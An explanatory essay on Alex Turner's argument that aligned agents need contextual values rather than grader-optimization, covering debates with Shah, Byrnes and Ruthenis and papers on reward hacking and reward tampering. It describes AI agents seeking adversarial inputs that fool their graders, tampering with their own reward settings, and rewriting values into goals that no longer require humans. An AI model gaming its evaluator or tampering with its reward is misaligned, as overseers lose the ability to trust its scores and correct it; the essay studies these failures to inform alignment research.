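# Alex Turner's case that an aligned agent needs neither robust values nor a robust grader

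## The design Turner argues against: an agent that seeks high grades for its plans

"Alignment allows 'nonrobust' decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading" is an essay by Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Turner argues that an agent that cares about some outcome can bring it about even if its values are patchy and imperfect. Turner thinks an agent that aims to earn high scores for its plans leaves no such room for imperfection, because it will look for plans that fool whatever scores them.

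GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, dates the essay to 29 November 2022. Two earlier posts lead up to it. Turner wrote the first, "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs", with Garrett Baker, and GreaterWrong lists it under 18 November. He then asked several readers what they took it to mean and concluded that many had missed its point. The second post, "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans", followed on 26 November. Most of the case against the scoring design is in these two posts, and the essay sets out the alternative.

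Turner's running example is a machine that makes diamonds. It comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment, where the diamond-maximizer problem is to describe a program that would create as much diamond as it could. Diamond is much easier to define than human values, so any difficulty that remains cannot come from the vagueness of the goal. A simplified version of the problem gives the agent unlimited computing power and does not require it to reason about its own thinking. According to the Arbital entry, the main remaining difficulty is connecting "diamond" to the agent's picture of the world. Turner suspects that the simplifications backfire and may make the problem unsolvable, because they encourage a design that scores every possible plan and executes the highest-scoring one.

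The alternative draws on shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope began to work out in early 2022. The theory holds that reinforcement builds up many separate influences on decisions, rather than a single goal, and that each influence is active in certain contexts. These influences, called shards, make up the values of a person or a trained network. For example, people tend to care more about someone they can see, which shard theory attributes to their having learned to care mostly in other people's company. Pope said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that human values lie both in which plans come to mind and in preferences among those plans. A person wondering how to get someone's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her clear.

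### The actor, the grader and two children

In the design that Turner attacks, one part of the system, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, takes a plan and returns a score for how good it is. A designer who wants diamonds then has two jobs. Outer alignment, in this setting, means finding a grader whose scores track diamonds well enough. Inner alignment means training the actor to want high scores, ideally so that it picks

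argmax over p of Grader(p),

the plan p that scores highest among all the plans it could propose. Turner's complaint is that the designer can succeed completely at inner alignment and still not have an agent that cares about diamonds. The actor cares about scores, and diamonds matter to it only as long as making them is the best way to score.

Turner explains the difference with a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. Suppose she could choose what he cares about. Turner's "evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. The "value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well.

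At first the two behave much alike. Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate his plans and chooses the plan with the highest rating. While he is young, that plan is to work honestly. Then he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher. His model now rates plans that put him near the gym teacher slightly too high, and he puts a little less effort into his work. Much later, when he understands her thoroughly, he finds that if he writes a strange string of symbols on a blackboard with his head cocked at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of 10 million, when good plans used to get 8 or 9. This plan is an adversarial input, meaning that it makes an evaluator return a score far above what the plan deserves. He has no reason to reject it, because he wanted a high rating all along.

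Value-child could be just as clever and discover the same trick, but scribbling on a blackboard involves no hard work, so the plan does not appeal to him. He does not look for ways to fool himself. Turner allows that value-child can go wrong in other ways, since he might eat too much candy and strengthen his taste for it, and that the values of a very intelligent agent still matter a great deal.

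Turner anticipates the objection that value-child behaves well only because the story gives him the right values. He replies that getting the child to care about hard work would at least work if a designer achieved it, whereas getting him to care about ratings would fail even if the designer succeeded. How to train such values into a machine is a separate part of the case.

Turner calls an agent like evaluation-child a grader-optimizer, meaning that its main or only goal is to make a grader's output as high as possible. Some readers took the term to cover anything that scores its options. After a discussion with fellow alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, Turner added a clarification on 26 December 2022. A person who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is using a grader but is not a grader-optimizer. They would be one if their only goal in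 life were to find and carry out the plan they would rate as the most fun. Turner also describes two scenes with a character called Bill. In the first, Bill's diamonds have vanished from his workshop and he considers ways to get them back, such as calling the police. In the second, he lies on his bed and studies psychology and neuroscience for ways to make himself believe that he owns diamonds. Bill is a grader-optimizer only in the second scene. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah has challenged the definition, and the dispute depends on how an agent that values diamonds would plan.

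The term describes what the trained agent wants, regardless of how it was trained. Suppose a developer watches an agent move around a room and gives it a reward of +1 each time it touches a diamond. The developer is grading the agent, and Turner doesn't object to that. In his view, reward reshapes the circuits that produce the agent's behaviour, and the resulting agent need not want reward or high grades.

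The objection also applies when the agent doesn't break into the machinery that computes its score. The grader need not even physically exist. The grade could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. Even though Einstein is dead, an actor could still search for plans that he would have overrated.

### Why searching harder makes it worse

Any evaluator overrates some options. Someone who picks the option with the highest score is therefore more likely to pick an overrated one than someone who picks at random. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of options.

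The chance that an agent executes a plan its grader wrongly scores highly grows quickly with the number of plans it considers. To illustrate with invented figures that are not Turner's, suppose a grader is accurate on almost all plans, but one in a million gets the top score whatever it would really do. If an agent draws n plans at random, the chance that they include at least one of these misgraded plans is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 3 in a million for 3 plans, 63% for a million plans, and 99.995% for 10 million. The agent executes the plan with the highest score, and a misgraded plan outscores every accurately graded one, so these are also the chances that it executes a misgraded plan.

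A better grader lowers the risk only until the agent compares more plans. If one plan in a billion fools the grader, an agent that compares 10 million plans runs a risk of about 1%, but one that compares 10 billion again runs a risk of 99.995%. With ten options at each step, planning just three steps further produces a thousand times as many plans. These figures also understate the risk because they assume that plans are drawn at random, whereas a grader-optimizer that understands its grader can search directly for plans that fool it.

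Turner thinks everyone is subject to the curse to some degree. A researcher choosing among three projects for next month may be grumpy while thinking about the best one and pass it over. The loss is small because the errors are small and there are few options. The people who first described the curse proposed starting from a prior expectation of how good plans usually are and distrusting very high scores accordingly. Turner quotes Arbital's reply that the prior will have flaws of its own, and that a wide enough search will find them.

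The curse is at its strongest in argmax over plans, where the agent scores every possible plan and executes the one with the highest score. AIXI, a well-known mathematical idealization of an intelligent agent, works in this way. Turner and Baker go through three graders that such an agent might use to count diamonds:

- A group of enhanced humans thinks about each plan for 5,000 years and writes down how many diamonds it would yield. Among all possible plans there is one that impairs their thinking and makes them write down a huge number.
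- A formula counts the diamond crystals that the agent's model predicts for a date 100 years away. The winning plan may produce diamonds that last just long enough to be counted, or may exploit a mistake in the model.
- The score is the strength with which the agent's own learned concept of diamond responds. The winning plan then makes whatever objects excite that concept most, which need not be diamonds.

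Simpler goals do not seem to help. Turner expects the same failure when the goal is petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe, and infers that the problem lies in the design rather than the goals. For tic-tac-toe, Turner specifies that the agent can act on the wider world, which is necessary because a program confined to the nine squares has very little to exploit.

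Turner concedes an exception that a correspondent pointed out. A grader could give 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact manner and 0 to everything else, and no plan would fool it. Turner therefore narrowed the claim to say that nobody knows how to build an argmax agent that does what its designers wanted by picking a plan they could not have specified themselves.

One possible fix is to make the grader smarter as the actor gets smarter, on the grounds that checking a plan is easier than devising one. Turner answers that checking is no longer easier once the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit its weaknesses. Another is to have the agent accept any plan that scores above a high threshold, but plans that pass may still tend to involve building a dangerous superintelligence.

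Turner's answer to quantilizing is weaker. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of it. Turner asks which distribution and cut-off would yield mostly real diamonds, and doubts that a uniform distribution would do. These questions are fair, but they do not refute quantilizing. In the invented example above, an agent that picks at random from the top 1% raises the share of fooling plans at most a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, however many plans there are. However, the agent gives up most of the benefit of searching widely, and someone still has to supply a base distribution in which fooling plans are rare.

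Turner also has a more general reason for distrusting such patches, the non-adversarial principle from earlier alignment writing: "We should not be constructing a computation that is trying to hurt us." The actor-and-grader design has one part that tries to trick the other, which must then resist being tricked. This is like building a toaster with a heating element to warm the bread and a small refrigerator to cool it down again. Even if the grader is never fooled, the system uses computation both on trying to trick it and on preventing those tricks from working.

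### The proposals it rules out, and the odds

Turner applies this argument to several well-known proposals. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Turner thinks the problem is manageable when the set of actions is small, but that if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, a smart agent will find some that exploit the overseer. Amplification builds a stronger overseer out of humans who have AI assistants. Turner rejects the versions in which the trained agent's ultimate goal is that overseer's approval.

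Indirect normativity means pointing an AI at a procedure for working out what is good instead of stating the goal directly. Turner rejects it where the AI seeks high marks from an idealized judge, such as a simulation of a wiser humanity. An AI would not be a grader-optimizer if it worked out which program a wise and altruistic humanity would recommend, ran that program and shut itself off, though Turner thinks this has almost no chance of working in time.

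All of these proposals would need robust grading, which stays accurate on every plan the agent could find, including plans chosen to fool the grader. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, the next post in the series, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Turner grants that safe graders may exist as mathematical objects, but is about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, and Turner gives no calculation for them.

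Formal work gives the pessimism some support. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) contains a proof about pairs of reward functions, where one represents what the designer wants and the other is the proxy that the agent optimizes. A pair is unhackable if no change in the agent's behaviour can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. When the agent can adopt any policy, only trivial pairs are unhackable. Designers can respond by restricting the available policies, limiting the optimization, or no longer relying on optimizing reward functions. Turner's proposal comes closest to the last of these.

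A later AAAI paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), examines how hard it is to cover a large space of situations. It models alignment as a conversation in which humans and AIs start with different beliefs about which of D possible states the world is in, and exchange messages until their expectations of how good things are nearly match. If the agents have limited computing power and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, then for some starting beliefs the number of samples they need grows like e to the power D. With only 100 states, that is already around 10⁴³. If the agents have unlimited computing power, the amount of communication needed in the worst case grows in proportion to D, assuming that each bit of a message shifts the odds by no more than a fixed factor and that the agents reach common beliefs by a particular route. Nayebi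 concludes that in large state spaces "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because finite sampling misses rare and very harmful states, and recommends that overseers concentrate on the situations where safety is most at stake.

This supports Turner's premise that nobody will get a grader that is right everywhere. It is a worst-case result, with starting beliefs chosen to make agreement hard, and nothing in the model searches for the states that sampling missed. The claim that a grader-optimizer would search for them still rests on Turner's argument about motives. The bounds also don't distinguish between an AI that seeks grades and one that has its own values. They would apply equally to an AI that values diamonds if its idea of a good outcome had to match its designers' across the whole space, so Turner also needs to show that a value can work without matching everywhere.

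## Why values that steer decisions can be imperfect

A value can be wrong in some cases and still guide decisions well, provided the agent doesn't search for those cases. Turner's argument depends on treating values as shards, which are influences on decisions that are active in certain contexts. For example, in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, someone who values doing well at school has a shard that favours plans leading to things like learning, good grades and the respect of classmates.

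Two students can have somewhat different versions of this value. One might care slightly more about grades and spend more time on test-taking tricks, while the other cares slightly more about learning and forgets some quizzes while reading extra physics books. Both will probably learn a lot and get good grades. Turner doesn't think there is one correct way to value school.

### The candy shard

Turner writes an agent's policy as a function π: C → A, where C is the set of mental contexts that matter for decisions and A is the set of actions. Turner notes that this is a simplification, because people also decide what to think about next. The policy is the whole brain or network, and a value is a subcircuit of it.

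The main example is a person who values candy. Their candy shard consists of a few thousand small rules, which tens of thousands of rewarding experiences have built up over a lifetime. Turner gives three of them, roughly as follows:

- If there is candy in the centre of the visual field, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
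- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

Without the third rule, the person no longer salivates at the word but still grabs candy and makes plans to get it. If the hunger threshold in that rule drops from 20 to 14, they also salivate when they are a little less hungry. If the trigger changes from "candy" to "sweets", they respond to a different common word. Turner thinks the person would probably still value candy after many such changes. But if "flower" replaced "candy" in every rule, they would have a strange new value and eat flowers when hungry.

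A missing rule matters only in situations where it would have made a difference, whereas a flaw in a grader matters as soon as a search finds it. Suppose, for illustration, that a value gives bad guidance in one situation in a million. An agent that meets 10,000 situations has about a 1% chance of meeting a bad one. A grader-optimizer that compares 10 million plans is almost certain to find an equally rare flaw in its grader.

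This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of values. C is a set of mental contexts, so thinking about a plan is itself a context, and an agent that thinks about 10 million plans exposes its values to 10 million contexts. Values keep their advantage only if the agent has some reason to avoid thinking about plans that would trigger errors in its values, and Turner's account of planning has to explain that reason.

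Turner lists four factors that seem to determine whether a person still prioritizes candy:

- **The core concept.** It has to survive, but only roughly. Two people can have different concepts of candy and both value it.
- **The strength and breadth of the contexts.** The more situations in which the shard affects decisions, the more likely candy is to remain a big part of the person's life.
- **How often the shard activates.** Someone who never gets into a situation that activates it won't eat much candy.
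- **Reflectivity.** Turner calls this more complicated and uncertain, and leaves it open.

The third factor also means that a bad influence can do little harm if it rarely activates. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, he will stay away from it and try to get rid of the influence. But a man who had never been to the house wouldn't know to avoid it, and an AI could likewise have bad influences it has had no chance to discover.

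Turner quotes Charles Foster in a footnote, but doesn't answer his point that dependence on context can also work against the designer. Even if training gives an AI the right influence in one context, that influence may not activate in another where the designer wants it. The problem matters most for an AI trained in one setting and used in many others. A diamond shard with a few missing rules is a minor problem, but if the shard only activates in rooms like those used in training, the AI could fail to pursue diamonds anywhere else.

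### Why "maximize my candy value" is a type error

In programming, a type error is an attempt to apply an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. Turner thinks people make this mistake when they talk about maximizing a value. Maximizing requires a quantity, but a shard takes in a mental context and steers decisions. It need not rank its outputs, let alone give them numbers.

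Taken literally, maximizing the candy shard would mean finding whatever makes its output neurons fire fastest. Turner expects that this search would turn up some strange context that acts as an adversarial input, rather than a future with lots of candy. That would be true even for a person who cares about candy in the normal way. Turner is pretty confident that nothing in their own brain computes a version of their values that would still lead to candy if optimized as hard as possible.

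A defender of shard theory gives the example of a parent who says "I love my child unconditionally", then hears of a machine that would turn the child's brain into Napoleon's and realizes they would not love the result. On this view, the parent's value is the same as before. It never covered every conceivable child, and the parent now describes it more accurately.

Turner admits that the phrase "type error" is pedantic, since people who talk about maximizing their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about. The claim is also less general than it sounds, because some shards can produce a score. An appendix to the essay sketches a planning agent in code, and its diamond shard takes the predicted consequences of a plan and returns a score. The agent compares these scores and keeps changes that raise them. Turner needs only the weaker claim that the agent doesn't treat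 a high score as its goal.

This is also why Turner resists applying Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize it, to shards. In the usual formal version, V is the true goal, and someone optimizes U, a proxy that has tracked V in the past. A grader fits the role of U, but Turner argues that a shard doesn't, because it is part of what does the optimizing, with the help of the agent's knowledge and planning ability. Turner also doubts that there is a V, in the sense of a true set of goals behind a person's shards.

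Rohin Shah replied that Goodhart's law is a problem for values-executors too. He didn't think either values or graders had to be perfect, and he was unsure which would degrade more gracefully. Turner then replaced "perfect" with "robust" throughout the essay. His revised claim is that a grader has to withstand an actor that is trying to fool it, while no actor is trying to fool the values.

Turner's argument about the mechanism has merit, but it doesn't settle Shah's question. An agent can do great damage without searching for flaws in its own values, and the damage a given flaw causes depends on what the agent does with it. Neither Turner nor Shah offers a measurement of that damage.

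Another reader objected that, to the designer, an agent that pursues its shards looks like it is searching for differences between those shards and what the designer wants. Turner answered that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. An AI that valued only paperclips would keep choosing plans that are bad for people, but it would have the wrong value rather than a damaged copy of the right one.

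Steven Byrnes questioned whether tolerance for missing pieces has anything to do with not having a grader. A grader could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, and take a weighted average. It would probably work as before without a few of those patterns. Byrnes thought Turner's real objection was to simple graders that nobody ever updates and that face an enormous range of possible plans.

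Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that using a grader doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer. In doing so, he conceded Byrnes's point about missing pieces. The candy shard still works after losing a rule because it has thousands of others, and a grader can have the same redundancy. Redundancy keeps the average score of ordinary plans steady, but it does much less to protect the highest score among billions of plans, where a single odd combination of patterns may be enough to raise it. Turner's case for values over graders therefore depends on whether the agent searches for such combinations, which the candy example can't show.

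### Small changes with large effects

Even without such a search, a small change to a value might produce a large change in behaviour. One commenter accepted that Turner had dealt with the optimizer's curse but doubted that values are naturally robust. The commenter cared about what the agent ends up doing, and saw no reason to think that its behaviour changes smoothly as its shards change. For example, strengthening the candy shard a little might suddenly make the agent want to kill all humans and take their candy.

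A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Turner warns against treating values as numbers, but suppose an agent adds up the pushes from two shards. Its candy shard has strength w. Buying candy yields 1 unit of candy and harms nobody, so its total is w. Robbing the shop yields 10 units, but a shard for caring about people pushes against it with strength 5, so its total is 10w − 5. The agent buys when w is 0.55, because 0.55 is more than 0.5. It robs when w is 0.56, because 0.6 is more than 0.56. A 2% change in the strength of one shard switches the agent from buying to robbing, although it would buy at any w between 0 and 0.55.

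Turner agreed with the commenter. He expects sudden shifts of this kind, which he calls phase changes, and considers them a key source of danger. He also thinks many changes won't cause one, and wants to understand which will. This is a substantial concession. Deleting the salivation rule is clearly harmless, but nobody can yet look at a trained network and tell which of its values are close to a tipping point. The candy example shows that values can be imperfect without disaster, but not how often this will happen.

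The same commenter also worried that learned values could be too vague. An AI that learned to "value humans" might keep them alive but comatose, or kill them and preserve their history. This could happen without adversarial input, because ordinary situations don't settle whether such outcomes count as valuing humans, and a powerful AI might have to decide.

### Will a mature agent turn its values into one goal?

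Thane Ruthenis accepts most of Turner's description as an account of how people usually behave, but thinks highly capable agents will stop behaving that way. Ruthenis imagines value-child, the boy who cares about working hard, moving to a tropical island during a pandemic. His school has gone online, his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him, and he can hear the ocean. Most of the cues that used to prompt him to work are gone.

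If the child's values were only habits tied to those cues, he would get little done until he had slowly formed new habits. But a thoughtful child could notice the problem on his first day. He could make working hard an explicit goal, predict what will distract him and plan around it. He would then have studied his own shard, worked out what it is for and added the answer to his picture of himself. Ruthenis argues that a value in this form can be maximized.

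Ruthenis describes this process in more detail in *Value Formation*. An agent starts with many simple heuristics, which respond to parts of its world model by recommending actions. Training then gives it a general search procedure that can find actions leading to any specified result. This procedure cannot directly access what the heuristics have learned, so the agent has to infer it, for example by imagining situations and seeing what the heuristics recommend. The agent can infer the goal of winning at chess from a heuristic that plays chess.

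The agent now has a collection of goals, each tied to certain contexts, and Ruthenis gives several reasons for it to combine them. An agent with conflicting heuristics will work against its own past and future efforts. Checking a long list of rules before every decision is slow. A unified goal also gives better guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. Combining the goals produces a wrapper-mind, an agent organised around one fixed goal.

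Ruthenis grants that small defects in a shard would not spoil the result of this process, because someone studying two slightly different candy shards would conclude that both are for getting candy. Ruthenis sees the danger in how the agent combines its values. A kind person who wants to cheer people up, be a good friend and never kill might combine these values into utilitarianism, drop the rule against killing and do terrible things with good intentions. An AI might likewise decide that its concern for humans serves a more abstract purpose that doesn't require humans.

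Another commenter answered that explicit goals don't free an agent from its shards. For value-child to adopt working hard as a goal and keep it in mind, some circuits formed by his past must already favour doing so. Ruthenis gave the example of someone who fears spiders but agrees to sleep in a haunted house for a bet, never picturing it in enough detail to trigger the fear. Ruthenis added that people who know they dislike spiders can check the plan for spiders in advance. The commenter agreed that people can learn to make such checks, but replied that without something in them that objects to spiders, they would note any spiders they found and carry on with the plan.

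The commenter also asked why an agent that feels a tug towards staying quiet at school would conclude that it should work as hard as possible everywhere. Ruthenis admitted being unsure of the mechanism, but suggested that a higher-level shard might plan on behalf of the others. This suggestion is much closer to the commenter's view than to the idea of a planner that no longer relies on its shards.

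Ruthenis and the commenter traced much of their remaining disagreement to how planning works. Ruthenis expects an agent to have a search procedure that is separate from its goals and works in much the same way for all of them. The commenter thinks planning consists of shards responding to a thought, producing another thought and responding to that, much as a language model writes by feeding its own output back in. Quintin Pope's remarks on AXRP in 2023 offer the commenter's view some indirect support. Pope said that deep learning was the only approach that had produced capable systems, and that an explicit search procedure along the lines of AIXI basically didn't exist. But the success of deep learning doesn't rule out Ruthenis's claim, which is about what a trained network might develop internally.

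The reply about spiders also answers only part of the worry. Even if shards maintain an explicit goal, that goal may be a simplified summary of them. "Work hard" leaves out the many occasions when value-child would rather see a friend. If he plans only to work hard, he may neglect his friends unless his other shards still have enough influence to interrupt the plan.

An agent also might not want to combine its values into a single goal. The commenter doubted that someone who values time with their family would first spend years working out a complete ranking of possible worlds. An AI that needed successors could copy itself instead of risking a new design. Ruthenis replied that a superintelligence could convert its values accurately, and would then have no reason to refuse if a single goal made it more effective. But an accurate conversion would preserve whatever the shards had cared about,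 including people. The kind person who becomes an extremist has converted their values badly, so the danger Ruthenis describes is greatest for an agent that can rewrite its values but can't yet do it well.

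## How a diamond-valuing agent would plan without fooling itself

An agent that searches through enough plans will come across some that its values misjudge, unless it has a reason to stay away from them. Turner argues that the ability to think about its own thinking gives the agent that reason. For example, a writer who wonders whether five more minutes would improve a paragraph is predicting the result of more thinking and deciding whether to do it. Turner calls an agent reflective if it can do this. He supposes that its world model, the part that predicts what would follow from a plan, also predicts the agent's own future mental activity. The agent's shards then steer what it thinks about next, just as they steer its other decisions.

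Suppose an AI that values diamonds could work on its method of synthesizing them. It could also look for plans by simulating hostile superintelligences, which would trick it into believing that the simulation itself makes vast numbers of diamonds. Turner argues as follows:

1. The agent chooses plans, including plans about what to think, by how many diamonds it predicts they will lead to.
2. It predicts that simulating the superintelligences would end in a trick and yield few diamonds.
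3. It predicts that work on synthesis would yield more.
4. It therefore works on synthesis and never examines the plan that would have fooled it.

Turner also illustrates this with two scores. The agent gives −1 to the act of evaluating the adversarial plan. If it did evaluate the plan, it would give the plan INT_MAX, the largest value a standard integer variable can hold, usually about 2.1 billion. A grader-optimizer seeks out that huge score. The diamond-valuing agent is still deciding whether to evaluate the plan, so it acts on the −1 and doesn't evaluate it.

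To avoid fooling itself, the agent has to recognize a bad line of thought from a rough description, before working through the details. That is easy when the description is "simulate a hostile superintelligence", but much harder when a plan looks like ordinary chemistry until the agent has examined it in detail.

Turner concedes that the agent may overrate a plan by accident or mispredict where its own thinking will lead, and that someone else could feed its diamond shard an adversarial input. But he claims that the agent won't push itself towards such inputs. One correspondent thought we have to live with the optimizer's curse, since the best anyone can do is take the plan with the best predicted result. Turner answered that small errors are different from maximal ones, and that an agent with some understanding of its own judgement can favour plans it is less likely to misjudge. This is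 a fair answer for accidents, but it does little against an outside adversary, who can search for the agent's weak points even if the agent doesn't.

Turner also imagines Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objecting that an AI implicitly considers more options as it improves itself, which should bring the curse back. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds would refuse an upgrade it expected to make it delude itself. The imagined Soares points out that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner accepts this but expects the AI to manage it, because it would have various advantages.

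### Mistaken by what standard?

An agent that distrusts its own evaluations seems to need something to compare them with. Vivek Hebbar, commenting on one of Turner's earlier posts, suggested an idealized utility function, U_ideal, which the agent's everyday evaluator, Eval, tries to approximate. Suppose Eval is used to rate the plan "search very widely and do whatever Eval scores highest". Eval can predict that a wide search would probably find a plan that scores high on Eval but low on U_ideal, so it gives the search a low score. By the same reasoning, the agent would replace Eval with a new evaluator that Eval rated as closer to U_ideal.

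Another commenter asked how anyone could be approximating a function they can't specify. This commenter believed in adversarial inputs for simpler reasons: they had done things they later regretted and had seen propaganda persuade people. A third suggested comparing foresight with hindsight. Suppose someone talks you into trying coffee, and you expect to like it but find it disgusting. You can tell your forecast was wrong by comparing it with your later reaction, without needing an ideal function.

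Turner doesn't think people have an idealized utility function in addition to their crude rules about food and the like. In his words, "It's shards all the way down, and all the way up." The shards that favour diamonds also favour improving the agent's judgement, because better judgement leads to more diamonds.

This explains how an agent could correct errors of fact. If a forecasting method keeps predicting diamonds that never appear, the agent has a reason to change it. But if the agent's concept of diamond includes a glassy imitation, its forecasts can all come true without revealing the problem. As Steven Byrnes pointed out, the AI decides for itself what counts as adversarial. Reflection protects the agent's existing values, whether or not its designers wanted them.

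### Argmax leaves no room for reflection

An agent that scores every possible plan never chooses what to think about, so it can't avoid considering plans that would fool it. This is Turner's main reason for calling argmax a misleading idealization of agency. It is also why he suspects Arbital's simplified diamond problem backfires. If real agents escape the worst of the optimizer's curse through reflection, the problem rules out the solution by assuming an agent that doesn't reflect.

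One commenter worried that an AI that didn't at least approximate argmax would lose out to a competitor that did. Turner thought the argmax agent would be the one to lose out, because it has to spend effort protecting its evaluator from its own search. That is a real disadvantage, but Turner doesn't show that it always outweighs the benefit of searching more widely. A less cautious competitor might do better for a long time before it found a plan that its evaluator wrongly rated highly.

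### The planning loop

The pseudocode in the essay's appendix works roughly like this:

1. Start with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. The world model predicts its consequences, and the diamond shard gives them a score.
2. Ask a generative model for five possible changes to the plan.
3. For each change, predict the consequences of the changed plan and score them.
4. If the score is higher than the current one, keep the change.
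5. Execute the plan. This may mean running a different kind of search, such as one for better ways to synthesize diamonds.

The printed code contains a slip. It stores the changed plan as `newPlan`, but then predicts the consequences of the old one:

`conseq = self.WM.getConseq(plan)`

The old plan can't score higher than itself, so the agent would never accept a change and would go on doing nothing. The line should evidently be:

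`conseq = self.WM.getConseq(newPlan)`

The code also executes the plan after a single round of five suggestions, but its comments describe an agent that keeps asking for more suggestions until it finds no improvement. Turner presents the code as a brief first attempt that leaves a lot out, and both slips are easy to fix.

More importantly, the loop has no step for deciding whether to evaluate a suggestion. A comment in the code describes the prediction of consequences as reflective, but the agent evaluates whatever the generative model suggests. If one of the five suggestions is a plan that would score INT_MAX, the agent computes that score and accepts the plan. It never runs the check on whether evaluating the plan is a good idea, which was supposed to return −1.

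The agent can still reflect when a suggested plan is itself a plan to think about something. If the generative model suggests a search through bizarre plans, a good world model will predict that the search ends badly, and the diamond shard will give it a low score. This stops the agent from starting a dangerous search, but not from accepting a fooling plan that the generative model suggests directly. The code relies on such suggestions being rare.

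### Is the loop a grader-optimizer?

The pseudocode surprised Rohin Shah because it looked like the kind of agent Turner was arguing against. The generative model and the loop seem to exist only to find plans that the diamond shard scores highly. If that makes the agent a grader-optimizer, Turner has described one that could plausibly work, and if it doesn't, Shah wanted to know what change would turn it into one.

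Shah set three conditions for a useful definition of "grader-optimizer". It should cover the systems that approval-directed agents, amplification and similar proposals might produce. It should exclude Turner's pseudocode. It should also imply a high chance of disaster that doesn't apply equally to values-executors. Without all three, the argument gives no reason to prefer shard theory to those proposals.

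Turner answered with the distinction between use and mention. "Diamonds are hard" uses the word "diamonds", while "'Diamonds' has eight letters" mentions it. Similarly, Turner's agent uses a score to steer its planning, whereas a grader-optimizer makes plans about the score. He compared his agent to gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its error. The resulting network can differ greatly from one picked at random from those with the lowest possible error.

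Shah thought picking such a network was a decent first approximation of what gradient descent does. Turner replied, citing Quintin Pope, that a small network can do better when it learns from a larger network's outputs than when it trains directly. That would be impossible if direct training already found the lowest error the small network could reach.

Turner is right that a limited search behaves differently from a perfect one, but this is true of both designs. A grader-optimizer that considered only five nearby changes at a time would also be unlikely to find the strange string of symbols that earned evaluation-child a rating of 10 million.

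Turner first proposed turning his agent into a grader-optimizer by replacing `diamondShard` with `diamondShardShard`, which would make the agent care about the output of a diamond grader. As Shah wrote them out, `diamondShard` looks up the number of diamonds in the predicted consequences, while `diamondShardShard` looks up the grader's predicted output. In both cases, the agent chooses plans by the output of a model that could be wrong, and the planner searches just as hard. Shah concluded that the danger depends on how poorly the diamond grader detects tricks. A grader that gave low scores to plans that would trick or replace it might work fine.

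Turner then said that his answer had been incomplete, because the generative model would change too. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating plans differently, because they have spent their lives caring about different things. Likewise, an agent rewarded in training for raising a grader's output will have learned tricks for doing so, and will readily think of studying the grader's code. An agent rewarded for collecting diamonds will mostly think of plans about diamonds.

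This is a much better answer, and Shah didn't dispute it. But he pointed out that the comparison then depends on each agent's training history, which Turner's argument about the two designs had left out. How training would produce the right history is a further question.

Turner admitted that he lacked a sufficient definition and was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line, so he had relied on examples. He still thought that he and Shah had largely resolved their disagreement. Shah did not, because he still had no coherent concept that counted approval-directed agents as grader-optimizers but excluded the pseudocode.

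Another commenter suggested looking at features instead, such as whether the agent searches near familiar plans and how well it predicts its own behaviour. These features vary by degree, and a designer can combine them in different ways. Turner agreed that mechanisms deserve more attention but still saw a natural category. The examples so far include clear cases at each end, but they don't establish a sharp boundary between them.

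### Judging the future by today's standard

Shah linked the `diamondShardShard` version to an older distinction between caring about outcomes and caring about a signal. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argued that reinforcement learning agents, which aim to maximize expected reward, will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. It proposed instead an agent that maximizes a utility function it doesn't know at first and has to learn from evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates the distinction with chess. An agent that cares about the state of the board tries to win, while one that cares about reward tries to make its sensors report the maximum.

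Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for each kind of agent. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and let Θ_t be the settings of the agent's reward function at that time. R(S_t; Θ_t) is the reward that those settings give to that state. At time k, a standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximize

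the sum over future times t of R(S_t; Θ_t).

It can raise this sum by improving the world or by changing the settings. With current-reward-function optimization, the agent instead tries to maximize

the sum over future times t of R(S_t; Θ_k).

An agent that judges every future state by its current settings can't raise a given state's score by changing those settings later. Turner's loop works the same way, because it evaluates predicted consequences with the agent's current diamond shard.

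Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. The agent can have a user correct the settings, or change them itself by stepping on special tiles. A standard agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collecting both.

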